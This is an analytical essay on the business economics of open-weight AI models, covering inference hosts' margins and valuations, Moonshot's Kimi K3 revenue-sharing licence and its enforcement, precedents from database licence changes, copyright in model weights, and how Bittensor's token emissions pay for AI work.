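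Free software is narrowing these leads. Sacra's *Fireworks AI*, a profile by a private-company research firm, names two free programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, as the main long-term threat to Fireworks. Baseten builds on both. Nvidia and the data company Snowflake also distribute serving software, so a new host can start with much of what an established one had to develop.

Customers who buy only hosted access can also leave easily. Hosts commonly copy the format of OpenAI's interface, so a program written for one host needs few changes to use another. Sacra's *Inference Commoditization Threatens Fireworks Margins* cites a customer who thought moving could take only a few hours. One interview is weak evidence, but the shared format makes the estimate plausible.

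A host's largest customers can also leave and run the models themselves. Companies with good engineers and heavy, predictable traffic can rent processors to do this, often at a lower cost, according to Sacra's *Fireworks Faces High-End Build Pressure*. These customers have the most reason to leave, and losing them does the most harm because steady traffic is what a host most needs to keep its own processors busy.

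### Revenue, margins and valuations

Investors have nevertheless put large sums into hosts. Fireworks raised $1.505 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $17.5 billion, according to its *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*. Its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, up from $250 million the previous October. Together AI raised $800 million the same month. Baseten raised $3 billion on 3 December in two parts, at valuations of $26 billion and $30 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation*). Investors had valued Baseten at $5 billion in January and $13 billion in June.

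| Host | Latest round | Valuation | Sales | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | $1.5bn, July 2026 | $17.5bn | Over $1bn annualised revenue | About 50% (Sacra's estimate) |
| Together AI | $0.8bn, July 2026 | $8.3bn | Over $1.15bn in annual bookings | About 45% (Sacra's estimate) |
| Baseten | $3bn, December 2026 | $26bn and $30bn | Perhaps $1.8bn annualised revenue | Not reported |

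The Baseten revenue figure is a rough calculation. Sacra's *Baseten* estimates annualised revenue of $600 million in March, and the company says its recurring revenue has tripled since June. If June's figure was at least as high as March's, annualised revenue is now at least $1.8 billion. Together's bookings are the value of signed contracts, including revenue it has yet to earn.

The estimated margins are about twice Z.ai's hosting margin of 24.6%, even though Z.ai sells its own models. The estimates come from an outside firm rather than reviewed accounts, so the comparison is tentative. Fireworks has told investors it is aiming for a 60% margin, according to Sacra, while subscription software companies typically earn more than 70%.

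At a 50% margin, $1 billion of revenue leaves Fireworks $500 million a year to cover engineers, sales staff and any profit. Its investors valued it at 35 times that amount, or 17.5 times revenue. Together is valued at about seven times its bookings, though bookings and revenue are not strictly comparable. Sacra's *Together AI* reports that most of Together's revenue comes from renting out processors, so investors may value that business less than running and customising models.

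On paper, these companies have already reached the size that a large venture fund needs. An investor who bought Fireworks shares in July 2024, at a $552 million valuation, has a gain of about 32 times before dilution. That investor could do very well even if the business has no moat, but one who bought at a $17.5 billion valuation needs the company to earn lasting profits.

### Customising models

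Hosts now sell much more than access to open models. Fireworks reports that over 95% of the text tokens it serves come from models specialised on customers' own data, and Srivastava gave the same share for Baseten. The host makes such a model by training an open model further on examples from one customer's work. Together also offers this service, and its customer Decagon, which makes customer-service software, says it cut its inference costs sixfold after moving to Together.

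Customised models can leave processors idle. In the invented example, suppose ten customers each have a model that would keep a processor busy only 5% of the time. Running each model on its own processor would cost $20 per million text tokens. Low-rank adaptation keeps each customer's changes separate from the original weights, so all ten can share one processor. It would be busy half the time, and the cost would fall to $2. A customer running only its own model could not share the cost this way.

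Hosts can also charge customers for idle time. In July 2026, Together listed an Nvidia H100 processor at $3.99 an hour as part of a rented cluster and $6.49 an hour as a "dedicated endpoint", where Together runs one model for one customer, according to btw.media. Customers pay for every hour the endpoint is on, even when they send few or no requests. The 63% premium is a rough measure of what Together can charge for software and management on top of the chip.

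Whether customising creates switching costs is less clear. Blackbird's *Baseten*, an essay by one of Baseten's investors, argues that it does, because each use of a customised model produces data for improving it, which gives the customer more reason to stay after every round of training. Customer spending is consistent with this. According to TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models*, Baseten's net dollar retention was above 400%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were together spending more than four times as much, even after accounting for those who left. But a customer whose own product is growing fast will spend more with any host, and a few very large accounts can raise the figure a lot.

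Fireworks tells companies that they can "own" their models instead of renting them, which suggests a limit to its moat, because a company that owns its weights can take them elsewhere. Amazon's Bedrock service already lets customers import adapted versions of some open models, including Qwen. Customers can't easily take the tools around the model, such as those that collect training data, test each new version and put it into use. Rebuilding those tools takes longer than changing the address a program sends its requests to, but a customer's engineers can still do it.

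Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, shows that customising a model doesn't tie a customer to one host. *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) reports that Fireworks has depended on Cursor as a major customer, and Fireworks says it supports Cursor's coding models. Together also lists Cursor as a customer.

The quick turnover of open models could weaken or strengthen a host's hold on its customers. A company that customised last spring's model will probably want to start again from this autumn's better one, and could switch hosts when it does. But it might find it easiest to customise the new model with the host that already has its data and tests. Hosts have not sold customised models on a large scale for long enough to show which is more common.

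### Free tools for running models locally

Small open models don't need a host, because they can run on a customer's own computer. The most popular tool for this is Ollama, which downloads and starts a model with a single command. The company says 8.9 million developers use it each month, compared with the roughly 10,000 companies that were Fireworks customers in late 2025. Ollama raised $65 million in July 2026, bringing its total funding to $88 million (Dotson, 2026, *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform*).

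Ollama is free to use locally and earns money from a cloud service for models too large for a laptop, with subscriptions of up to $100 a month. If 1% of users bought the most expensive plan, the company would take in about $107 million a year, roughly a tenth of Fireworks' revenue. The cloud service competes with Fireworks and Together, and like them Ollama needs to keep processors busy. Its advantage is distribution, because users can start a larger model in Ollama's cloud with the same command they use to start a local one.

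Ollama's local tool depends on llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA on ordinary computers. The program stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in a laptop's memory.

Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, traced who wrote 7,681 changes that the project accepted up to March 2026. Individuals supplied about 65% of the changes in the early months and about 30% by 2026, as company staff and the core team contributed more. Companies that make models wrote only 6.7% of the changes to model support, the work needed to run those models. The core team and people whose employers the researchers couldn't identify wrote most of the model support changes.

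Chip makers did far more, because models that run well on their hardware help sell that hardware. By 2026 Nvidia's engineers were writing about half the changes to Vulkan support, the part of llama.cpp meant to work on any maker's graphics chips. Some of their additions work only on Nvidia's chips. Lee and colleagues counted changes, which measure effort rather than use or income, and had to infer many contributors' employers from incomplete profiles.

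Gerganov founded a company in June 2023 to support the project. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross invested, but the company had no clear business model. In February 2026 the team joined Hugging Face, which earns money from paid versions of its platform and benefits when more people download models from it. The code is still free for anyone to use. Millions of people run models with llama.cpp, directly or through tools such as Ollama, but the income from that use has gone mainly to companies that sell chips or cloud services, or that run sites where people find models.

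### Competing with the large cloud companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google own processors that most independent hosts have to rent. Suppose a large cloud company's own processor costs it $1.40 an hour, while the host in the earlier example pays $2. If both run the same software at full use, a million text tokens cost the cloud company $0.70 and the host $1.00. The host's software has to be 43% faster to match the cloud company's cost. If it's twice as fast, the host is cheaper, at $0.50, until the cloud company adopts equally good free software and its cost falls to $0.35. Some developers also want a share of hosts' revenue, which would add to the host's costs.

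Large cloud companies were not fully using this advantage in July 2026. Amazon charged $3.93 to $4.33 an hour for a single H100 booked in advance, while Together charged $3.99 on demand and the smaller cloud company Nebius charged $3.85. The offers differ in what they include, as btw.media warns. Processors were scarce, and a company that can rent out all the processors it owns has little reason to cut prices.

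Large cloud providers may not need lower prices to compete with these hosts. A business that already uses Amazon's cloud can add Bedrock without a new security review or contract, and Sacra considers this kind of bundling the most serious competitive threat to Fireworks. Fireworks now sells through Amazon and Microsoft, which brings it customers but makes it depend on two competitors. Nvidia, which invested in the latest rounds of all three hosts, also runs a marketplace for renting processors.

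Investors who back the hosts point mainly to growth. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Fireworks, told Renbarger and Weber that the hosts' revenue momentum was "hard to deny". A sceptical investor replied that venture firms seemed to be applying a multiple to revenue and assuming that margins didn't matter. Rapid growth during a shortage shows that customers want hosted open models, but it is weak evidence of what they will pay when capacity is plentiful.

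Hosts are trying to reduce their disadvantage by controlling more of their hardware. Together AI opened its own data centre in Maryland in 2025, and its *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026) describes commitments from new investors to finance more than 500 megawatts of additional computing capacity. Baseten also plans to buy data-centre capacity. Owning processors keeps the supplier's profit in the company, but it also makes a fall in prices more dangerous. If a host had committed to $2 an hour for four years and the market rate dropped to $1.20, a newcomer with the same software could produce a million text tokens for $0.60 while the established host still paid $1.00.

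Baseten also intends to list its shares, which would require it to publish its gross margin.

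## Can a licence win back what open weights give away?

A host such as Fireworks earns money from models that other companies paid to train. A developer can release its weights and still claim part of that money through a licence that requires some users to pay. Most people can use the model for free, but companies that resell it need the developer's agreement. In Helmer's terms, the developer is trying to create a cornered resource by legal means, much as a patent did for Google's search method.

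### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. The licence, printed in full in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, begins much like the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. Anyone may use, copy, modify and sell the model, subject to a few conditions.

The main condition in Moonshot's K3 licence applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which let outsiders use or further train a language model and give them real control over the inputs, settings or training data. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

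The licence's $20 million threshold counts all the revenue of the company and its affiliates, although some press accounts describe it as revenue from hosting. A retailer with $1 billion in sales and a tiny hosting subsidiary would need an agreement, while an independent host with $15 million in sales would not. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

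The licence exempts several other groups:

- A company may run K3 for its own staff, however large it is.
- A company that builds K3 into a specific feature of a product does not count as a host, and neither does one that only passes requests to a model hosted elsewhere.
- Customers who use K3 through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner" need no agreement of their own.

Under a separate condition, products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Customers of certified partners are exempt from this too, so a large software company that doesn't want a Chinese model's name in its product has a reason to buy from a host that has signed with Moonshot.

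The display rule is older than the rest. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, notes that it was the only change Moonshot made to the MIT licence for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Under those terms Amazon could host a Kimi model without asking permission, and it added Kimi K2.5 to Bedrock in February 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026).

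The K3 licence sets no price and gives Moonshot no right to inspect a host's accounts. Those terms have to come from the separate agreement, so reaching the $20 million threshold only starts a negotiation.

### What a 30% share is worth

Moonshot has asked large hosts for up to 30% of what they earn from K3, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*. Moonshot itself charges about $3 per million input text tokens and $15 per million output text tokens. A 30% share of that output price would be about $4.50 per million tokens.

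| Output text tokens hosts sell in a year | Hosts' sales at $15 per million | Moonshot's income at 20% | Moonshot's income at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $15m | $3m | $4.5m |
| 20 trillion | $300m | $60m | $90m |
| 67 trillion | $1bn | $200m | $300m |
| 140 trillion | $2.1bn | $420m | $630m |

The income in the last row would cover a research budget the size of Z.ai's, about $630 million a year. The volume needed is smaller if hosts also pay a share of their input sales. If an agent reads ten text tokens for every one it writes, hosts earn another $30 from input, at list price, for each million output text tokens. They would then reach $2.1 billion in sales with about 47 trillion output text tokens, although discounts for repeated input would raise the number of tokens needed.

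Collecting a share of another host's sales can be more profitable than hosting. At Z.ai's hosting margin of 24.6%, a developer keeps $3.69 of every $15 of output it sells from its own servers. It would get $4.50 from another host's sale at the same price, without needing any processors. But at the 75% margin that Epoch AI attributes to DeepSeek, the developer would keep $11.25 from its own sale.

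A share also raises the price that rival hosts must charge. The lowest price at which a host covers its costs is:

lowest price = inference cost ÷ (1 − share)

If inference costs $7 per million tokens, a host that pays Moonshot 30% of its revenue must charge at least $10 to break even, while Moonshot can charge as little as $7. To match that price, the host would need to run K3 for 30% less than Moonshot does. The revenue share therefore makes hosts bear part of the cost of training.

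Moonshot's licence fee is expensive for hosts. A host with a 50% gross margin, Sacra's estimate for Fireworks, spends $7.50 to produce output it sells for $15. After paying Moonshot $4.50, or 30% of revenue, it keeps $3, a margin of 20%. To keep the original $7.50, it would have to raise its price to about $21.

Early prices are consistent with a common price floor but don't prove one exists. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* found that Together and Modal charged about the same as Moonshot, and DigitalOcean slightly less. Prices often varied far more among hosts of the older open models that He and colleagues tested. The Wallstreetcn article found no evidence that Moonshot sets its partners' prices, and hosts may have had no reason to undercut one another while K3 was new and processors were scarce.

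### The deals so far

Smaller companies signed first. In July the Chinese IT company Chinasoft said it had agreed to share revenue from Kimi models, and Reuters' sources said some smaller cloud platforms had signed similar agreements. Together AI announced a partnership that also covers Moonshot's future open-weight models.

Microsoft's customers got K3 before Microsoft had a deal of its own. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that by 30 July they could use it through Fireworks, which supplies the inference while Microsoft handles purchasing and billing. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, classes the service as a non-Microsoft product and warns that customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems. The licence's exemption for passing on requests appears to cover this arrangement.

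In late August Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties had not settled how to divide the revenue, what data Moonshot could see, or how to audit the number of text tokens sold.

Amazon added K3 to Bedrock in September. The Chinese outlets Yicai and TMTPost (*亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*) reported on 21 September that the revenue sharing had taken effect, with payments based on customers' use of the model. They also reported a similar arrangement with Alibaba's cloud business. Neither gave a percentage, so Moonshot may have accepted much less than 30%.

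Amazon took eight weeks to offer K3 on Bedrock after Moonshot published the weights, compared with about two weeks for K2.5. The need to negotiate may explain the longer delay, but K3 is also a much larger model, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened in July to put Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

Amazon could earn money from K3 in the meantime. Customers can rent Amazon's machines and run the model themselves, and HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* describes two ways to do so. The customer is then the one using K3, and the licence requires nothing for internal use. Amazon collects the rent and seems to owe Moonshot no share of it. Few customers are likely to do this, because K3 is so expensive to run.

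### Other ways to hold something back

The best-known limit on an open-weight model is in Meta's Llama licences, which require a company to get Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. This stops a few companies, such as Google and ByteDance, from using Llama freely, but almost every company that hosts the model is exempt. The test applies only at release, so a company that grows past 700 million later is not affected.

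Meta still received a percentage of the revenue that some companies earned from hosting Llama, according to a court filing made public in March 2025 in a copyright suit by book authors. Moonshot's request was therefore new mainly in its size and in the clause that backs it up.

Chinese developers' licences differ widely.

| Model | Who needs the developer's agreement for commercial use |
|---|---|
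| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Hosting companies whose total revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $20m in 12 months |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies earning over $20m a year from the product that uses it |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters (Alibaba) | Large hosting businesses and large makers of AI work assistants |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Hosting companies whose total revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $10bn in 12 months |
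| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen 3.8-Max 27B, Tencent's Hy4 preview | Nobody |

Alibaba's clause is broader than Moonshot's in one respect. It covers "AI work assistants", which according to Wallstreetcn include separate coding and office products, so Alibaba can ask for money from companies that build applications as well as those that host models. The maker of a coding tool built on K3 owes Moonshot nothing. MiniMax requires even small users to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company once. Z.ai's clause appears to concern security rather than money, since it requires a safety review and applies only to the very largest cloud companies.

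TMTPost's *免费的代价* (2026) explains the licensing differences by where each company earns its money. Z.ai sells mostly through its own interface, so it benefits when a freely licensed model introduces more developers to its products. A company that relies on other hosts needs a clause that makes those hosts pay. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same article reports that Moonshot also gets more than 70% of its revenue from its interface.

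A developer can avoid licensing disputes by keeping its best model closed. Google and OpenAI publish small models and sell the large ones. Alibaba uses a licence to similar effect, restricting only the larger Qwen 3.8-Max. Meta kept Muse Spark closed but promised the weights of a smaller version, Muse Glimmer. According to RedMonk, Meta announced a newer Glimmer before delivering those weights, and said the new weights were also coming "soon". Under this approach, other hosting companies can compete only on the small models. But customers of a small model are also the most able to run it themselves, as Stability AI discovered.

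A developer can also delay publishing its weights. Moonshot was K3's only seller for 11 days, about a tenth of the 111 days between K3's launch and the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights in November. It ran short of computing capacity, so it could not make full use of even those 11 days. A delay of a hundred days would have covered nearly the whole period, but by then developers looking for an open model might have settled on DeepSeek or Qwen. RedMonk finds that delays are lengthening, and attributes them mainly to commercial motives rather than the safety reviews that used to cause them.

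### What happened when software companies tightened their licences

Four well-known software companies changed their licences to stop cloud providers from selling their products without paying.

| Company | Change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB (database) | October 2018: anyone selling the software as a service must publish all the code that runs the service | Amazon launched DocumentDB, its own imitation, in January 2019 |
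| Elastic (search) | January 2021: a similar rule, or a licence that bans resale as a service | Amazon copied the last open version and developed it as OpenSearch |
| HashiCorp (tools for setting up servers) | August 2023: no use in competing products, with each version becoming open after four years | Users and rival companies started OpenTofu |
| Redis (database) | March 2024: restrictions similar to Elastic's | Amazon, Google, Oracle and others backed Valkey |

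Such copies, known as forks, are legal because a new licence doesn't withdraw the old one from versions people already have. Volunteers and companies can keep developing the last open version. Amazon then gave customers a reason to move by pricing its Valkey service at least 20% below the equivalent Redis one.

The licence brought MongoDB some paying partners. In 2019 Alibaba's cloud business agreed to offer MongoDB under a commercial arrangement, much as it now does with Kimi. MongoDB's revenue rose from about $270 million in the year to January 2019 to about $2 billion six years later, and most of it came from the company's own hosting service. Elastic's revenue more than doubled in the four years after it changed its licence.

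Both companies were growing quickly beforehand, so their later growth is weak evidence of the licences' effect. In *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024), RedMonk analyst Rachel Stephens examined the financial results of several companies that had changed their licences, including MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp. Stephens found no clear sign that the changes increased revenue growth or company value. With so few companies, and no way to know how they would have done under their old licences, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

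The effect on contributors depended on who had been writing the code. Dawn Foster of CHAOSS, a project that studies the health of open-source communities, compared contributions before and after the forks. Company employees had written most of the code for Elasticsearch and for HashiCorp's main product, Terraform, and they continued to do so. Redis had relied much more on outside contributors, and most of the regular ones left for Valkey.

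Elastic began offering a recognised open-source licence again in 2024, and Redis did the same in 2025. Both said their earlier restrictions had achieved their aim, because Amazon was now maintaining its own version of each product. Redis also acknowledged that the restriction had damaged its relationship with its community.

An open model has few outside contributors to lose, and rivals can't easily fork it. They could continue from Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on looser terms, but matching K3 would take a lot of expensive training. An AI model is also usually much easier to replace than a database, whose customers have years of data stored in it and software written around it. A different model that is nearly as good is therefore a bigger threat to Moonshot than a copy of its own work.

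### Whether copyright covers weights

A copyright licence works by permitting something that would otherwise be illegal. RedMonk notes that whether copyright applies to weights is not settled law. If it doesn't, a host may not need Moonshot's permission.

The argument against copyright in model weights is that no person writes them. A training program adjusts trillions of numbers until the model's predictions improve, and American law requires a human author. The expense of training does not help, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, that copyright depends on originality, not effort. The argument for copyright is that engineers make creative choices about the data, the model's design and the training process, and that the weights express those choices as a compiled program expresses its source code.

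Other rights protect open weights only partly. European law protects databases that took substantial investment to make, but the right belongs to makers based in Europe, and weights may not count as a database. Publishing the weights ends any trade secret in them. A contract binds those who accept it, and Meta made people agree to its terms before downloading Llama from its official pages. But someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have agreed to them. Copyright covers the program files that come with a model, although free serving software such as vLLM can replace much of that code.

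Large hosts have reasons to sign anyway. An established cloud company would rather pay a share than become the test case, and an agreement can bring technical help and early access to the next model. DigitalOcean checked its K3 service against Moonshot's benchmarks, and Modal worked with Moonshot to support the model from the first day. Some cloud companies share revenue with Z.ai even though its licences don't require payment. Such cooperation may be worth more to Moonshot than its legal rights, but it lasts only while hosts want the next model.

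American sanctions are another danger. US officials have accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable and obtaining Nvidia chips illegally, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. If Washington banned payments to the company, Moonshot would lose its share whether American hosts had to drop K3 or stopped paying and kept running the weights they had already downloaded.

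### Counting what hosts sell

Revenue sharing requires agreement on what counts as revenue. This is fairly simple for a host that charges only per text token, but Wallstreetcn and TMTPost both point out that large cloud companies sell many products together in yearly contracts, with discounts and reserved capacity.

Suppose a bank signs a $50 million cloud contract at a 20% discount and uses K3 worth $2 million at list prices. Moonshot's 30% would be $600,000 at list price and $480,000 after the discount. If the cloud company included K3 free to win the contract, Moonshot could end up with nothing. If the bank rented processors by the hour to run K3, Moonshot and the cloud company would also have to decide how much of the rent was for the model.

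Moonshot needs usage records to check such figures, but the cloud company has promised to keep its customers' data private. An auditor who sees only totals could solve part of this problem, though the companies would still have to negotiate how to allocate discounts.

Customised models are harder to trace. The K3 licence covers derivative works, so it still applies after further training, but Moonshot can enforce it only if it knows that a product contains K3. In March 2026 Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Outsiders found out from an identifier in the software, and Cursor then confirmed it. Moonshot said that Cursor had authorised access through Fireworks, so there was no breach. A company that wanted to hide the model's origin could have changed the identifier.

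### When a cheaper free model appears

Any host that thinks Moonshot's price is too high can offer another model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose MIT licence requires no payment. Wallstreetcn regards 30% as the most a developer can ask while its model is in a strong position, and expects that position to weaken when a rival model performs similarly but has a lower inference cost or a looser licence.

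A licence that gives the developer a share of hosts' revenue can drive customers away by raising prices. Microsoft (2026) charged $4 per million output text tokens for Kimi K2.6 in April, while K3 costs $15 from Moonshot. K3's size explains part of the increase, but a host that must pass on 30% of every sale can't cut its price by as much when it saves on costs. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, a higher fee also gives customers less reason to stay. A licence that lets the developer set that fee makes the real market more like the model, including the risk that the developer charges too much.

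Moonshot has responded with new releases. K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring open-weight model in early December, so hosts that wanted the best open model still had a reason to deal with Moonshot. Its licensing income depends on releasing another top-scoring model every few months, and on research spending that the licence was meant to help pay for.

### Whether the result is still open source

K3 is open-weight but not strictly open source, because large hosts need permission to use it. One commenter on the model's Hugging Face page called it "a licensable model".

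Whether a licence counts as open source can affect sales. Many companies let engineers use software under pre-approved licences without consulting a lawyer, but a custom licence with revenue thresholds has to go through review. Elastic and Redis both returned to an open-source licence, which suggests the label had value to them. K3's licence matters less to companies that buy the model through Bedrock, under Amazon's terms, than to companies that run the weights themselves.

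The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, is promoting OpenMDW, a licence for developers who want to give away as much as possible. It covers the weights, code, data and documentation together, and grants permission under copyright, patents and other rights, so users don't have to know which of them applies to weights. It already governs 19 Nvidia models and others from IBM and Poolside. The Foundation submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative in mid-August 2026, and the discussion had more than 90 messages when RedMonk wrote about it. Critics objected to some of the licence's definitions and to its "triggers", the events that set off particular terms. RedMonk thought these objections might prevent approval.

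OpenMDW solves the uncertainty about copyright only for developers who aren't trying to charge. A developer can give up whatever rights it has without knowing what they are, but to charge hosts, Moonshot needs to own a right that they would infringe without a licence.

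## Can crypto tokens pay for open AI and protect it?

Moonshot's licence can bring in money only after Moonshot has trained a model, but a crypto token can pay for the training itself. A crypto token is a tradable digital asset whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

A project's software creates new tokens on a fixed schedule and gives them to contributors. Most contributors supply computing power or models, though some projects also pay for data. They sell some of their tokens to cover chips and electricity. The buyers are customers who need tokens to use the service, or investors who expect the price to rise. If nobody else is selling, the price holds steady only when:

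tokens issued per day × share sold × price = daily purchases by customers + daily purchases by investors

A new network has few customers, so investors have to buy almost all the tokens that contributors sell. The hope is that customers will take over the buying as the service improves.

Token holders say that tokens also provide a moat. Anyone can copy a network's code and weights, but the copy starts with no contributors and no demand for its token. In Helmer's terms, this advantage is a network economy. Bitcoin is the best evidence, since its code is free, yet the many currencies copied from it are worth far less.

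People value a currency because other people accept it, but a customer who wants a cheap answer from a model has little reason to care who holds the host's token. A rival can also issue its own tokens to pay people to join. In 2020 SushiSwap copied the code of the crypto exchange Uniswap, offered its own token to Uniswap's depositors, and drew away a large part of the deposits within weeks. Uniswap then issued its own token and recovered.

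### How Bittensor pays for work

Bittensor is the largest network that pays for AI work this way. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). As with Bitcoin, the supply of its token, TAO, is capped at 21 million, and the rate of issue halves at intervals. The first halving, in December 2025, cut the rate from 7,200 TAO a day to 3,600.

Bittensor has 128 subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as running models or renting out processors. A subnet's owner sets the task and the rules for judging it. "Miners" do the work, and "validators" test them and score the results. A validator's influence depends on its stake, which is the tokens it has committed to the network plus any that other holders have entrusted to it.

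About every 72 minutes, the network turns the scores into payments. Bittensor's *Emissions*, the official description of the rules, gives an example with three validators and three miners.

| | Stake | Score for miner 1 | Score for miner 2 | Score for miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator B | 35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator C | 25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
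| Ceiling | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of the miners' pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

A miner's ceiling is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake agree it deserves. Validator A, with 40% of the stake, was the only one to give miner 1 a score of 0.60. A and B together hold 75% and both gave it at least 0.20, so the network cuts A's score to 0.20. It then multiplies each score by the validator's stake and adds the results. Miner 1's total is 40 × 0.20 + 35 × 0.20 + 25 × 0.10 = 17.5, out of 67 for all three miners, so it receives about 26% of the pay. Without the ceiling it would have received 33.5%.

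By default, miners share 41% of what a subnet pays out, validators and the people who back them share another 41%, and the subnet's owner gets 18%. Validators earn more when they favor miners that other validators also rate highly.

The ceiling stops a validator with a small stake from enriching a friend, but not one with more than half of the total stake. If validator A held 55%, miner 1's ceiling would rise to 0.60 and miner 3's would fall to 0.10, matching the scores A gave them.

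### Who holds the stake

In more than half of the 64 subnets studied, fewer than 1% of wallets (accounts that hold tokens) held enough stake to form such a majority. Lui and Sun (2025) report this in *Bittensor Protocol*, which analysed 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

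Stake also predicted miners' rewards much better than performance did. The correlation between stake and reward was 0.50 to 0.80 in most subnets, compared with only 0.10 to 0.30 between performance score and reward.

These results have weaknesses. The performance score measures how much validators agreed about a miner, so it can't show whether the best models earned the most. The true concentration could be higher than measured because one person can own many wallets, or lower because one validator's wallet can hold stake from many people. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which has its own token-based AI platform. Their data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed its rules.

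### How subnets compete for new tokens

Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much of the daily issue of TAO each subnet received. Since then, every subnet has had its own token, which anyone can buy or sell for TAO in a pool that holds both. Miners, validators and subnet owners receive the subnet's token, while most of the new TAO goes into the pools, where it supports the price at which these recipients can sell their tokens.

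At first, a subnet's share of new TAO followed the price of its token. Some teams organised purchases to push the price up, collected the extra TAO and sold it slowly, according to kollab3's *Bittensor Ecosystem Deep Dive*.

In November 2025 Bittensor began to reward subnets for the net amount of TAO that people moved into them, and teams adapted to that too. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026), a report for the crypto trading firm FalconX, describes subnets spending their revenue on their own tokens to attract a larger share of the rewards. Others stopped paying miners, who tend to sell what they earn. By 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the miners' pay. It is unclear why those miners kept working. The report discloses that Gaspar owns a Bittensor data business, so these criticisms run against Gaspar's own interest.

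The rules changed again on 27 July 2026, according to Taostats' *How emission is determined*. A subnet's share now depends on its token's average price once more, but the network reduces it by the proportion of miners' pay that the subnet withholds. It then applies a formula that favours strong subnets. By default, the midpoint is the share of the 32nd-ranked subnet:

proportion kept = 1 ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ subnet's share)³)

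A subnet with twice the midpoint share keeps 89% of its claim, and one with half the midpoint share keeps 11%. The network then scales up all the reduced claims so that it still issues the full amount. This rule penalises teams that withhold miners' pay, but a team can still gain by raising the price of its own token.

### The subsidy and the customers

Bittensor issues 3,600 TAO a day, or 1.314 million a year. What this is worth in dollars depends on the price.

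| Date in 2026 | Price of one TAO | Value of a year's issue |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April, just before a leading team left | $338 | $444m |
| 7 September | $264.83 | $348m |
| 2 December | $181.01 | $238m |
| 8 December | $153.30 | $201m |

The April price comes from The Block, a crypto news site; the September price from Bevah's *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today* (2026); and both December prices from EconoTimes' *Bittensor (TAO) Near $153 as Price Stays Below Four Moving Averages* (2026). The number of tokens issued each day stayed the same throughout, but their value fell by more than half. Contributors pay for their processors in ordinary money, so they carry most of that risk.

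Estimates of what outside customers pay vary enormously.

| Estimate of customers' spending | Yearly amount | Subsidy at $238m as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All subnets, low estimate (April 2026) | $3m | 79 |
| Chutes only, from 30 days of fees | $5.9m | 41 |
| All subnets, high estimate (April 2026) | $15m | 16 |
| All subnets, from a disputed first-quarter figure | $172m | 1.4 |

The $3 million to $15 million range comes from *Bittensor and TAO* (2026), an independent analysis. Chutes, the largest subnet, hosts open models much as Fireworks does. The data site DefiLlama lists $481,708 in fees for Chutes over 30 days, or nearly $6 million a year at that rate, so the bottom of the range now looks too low for the whole network. But the fees include "sponsored" inference, which may not all come from outside customers.

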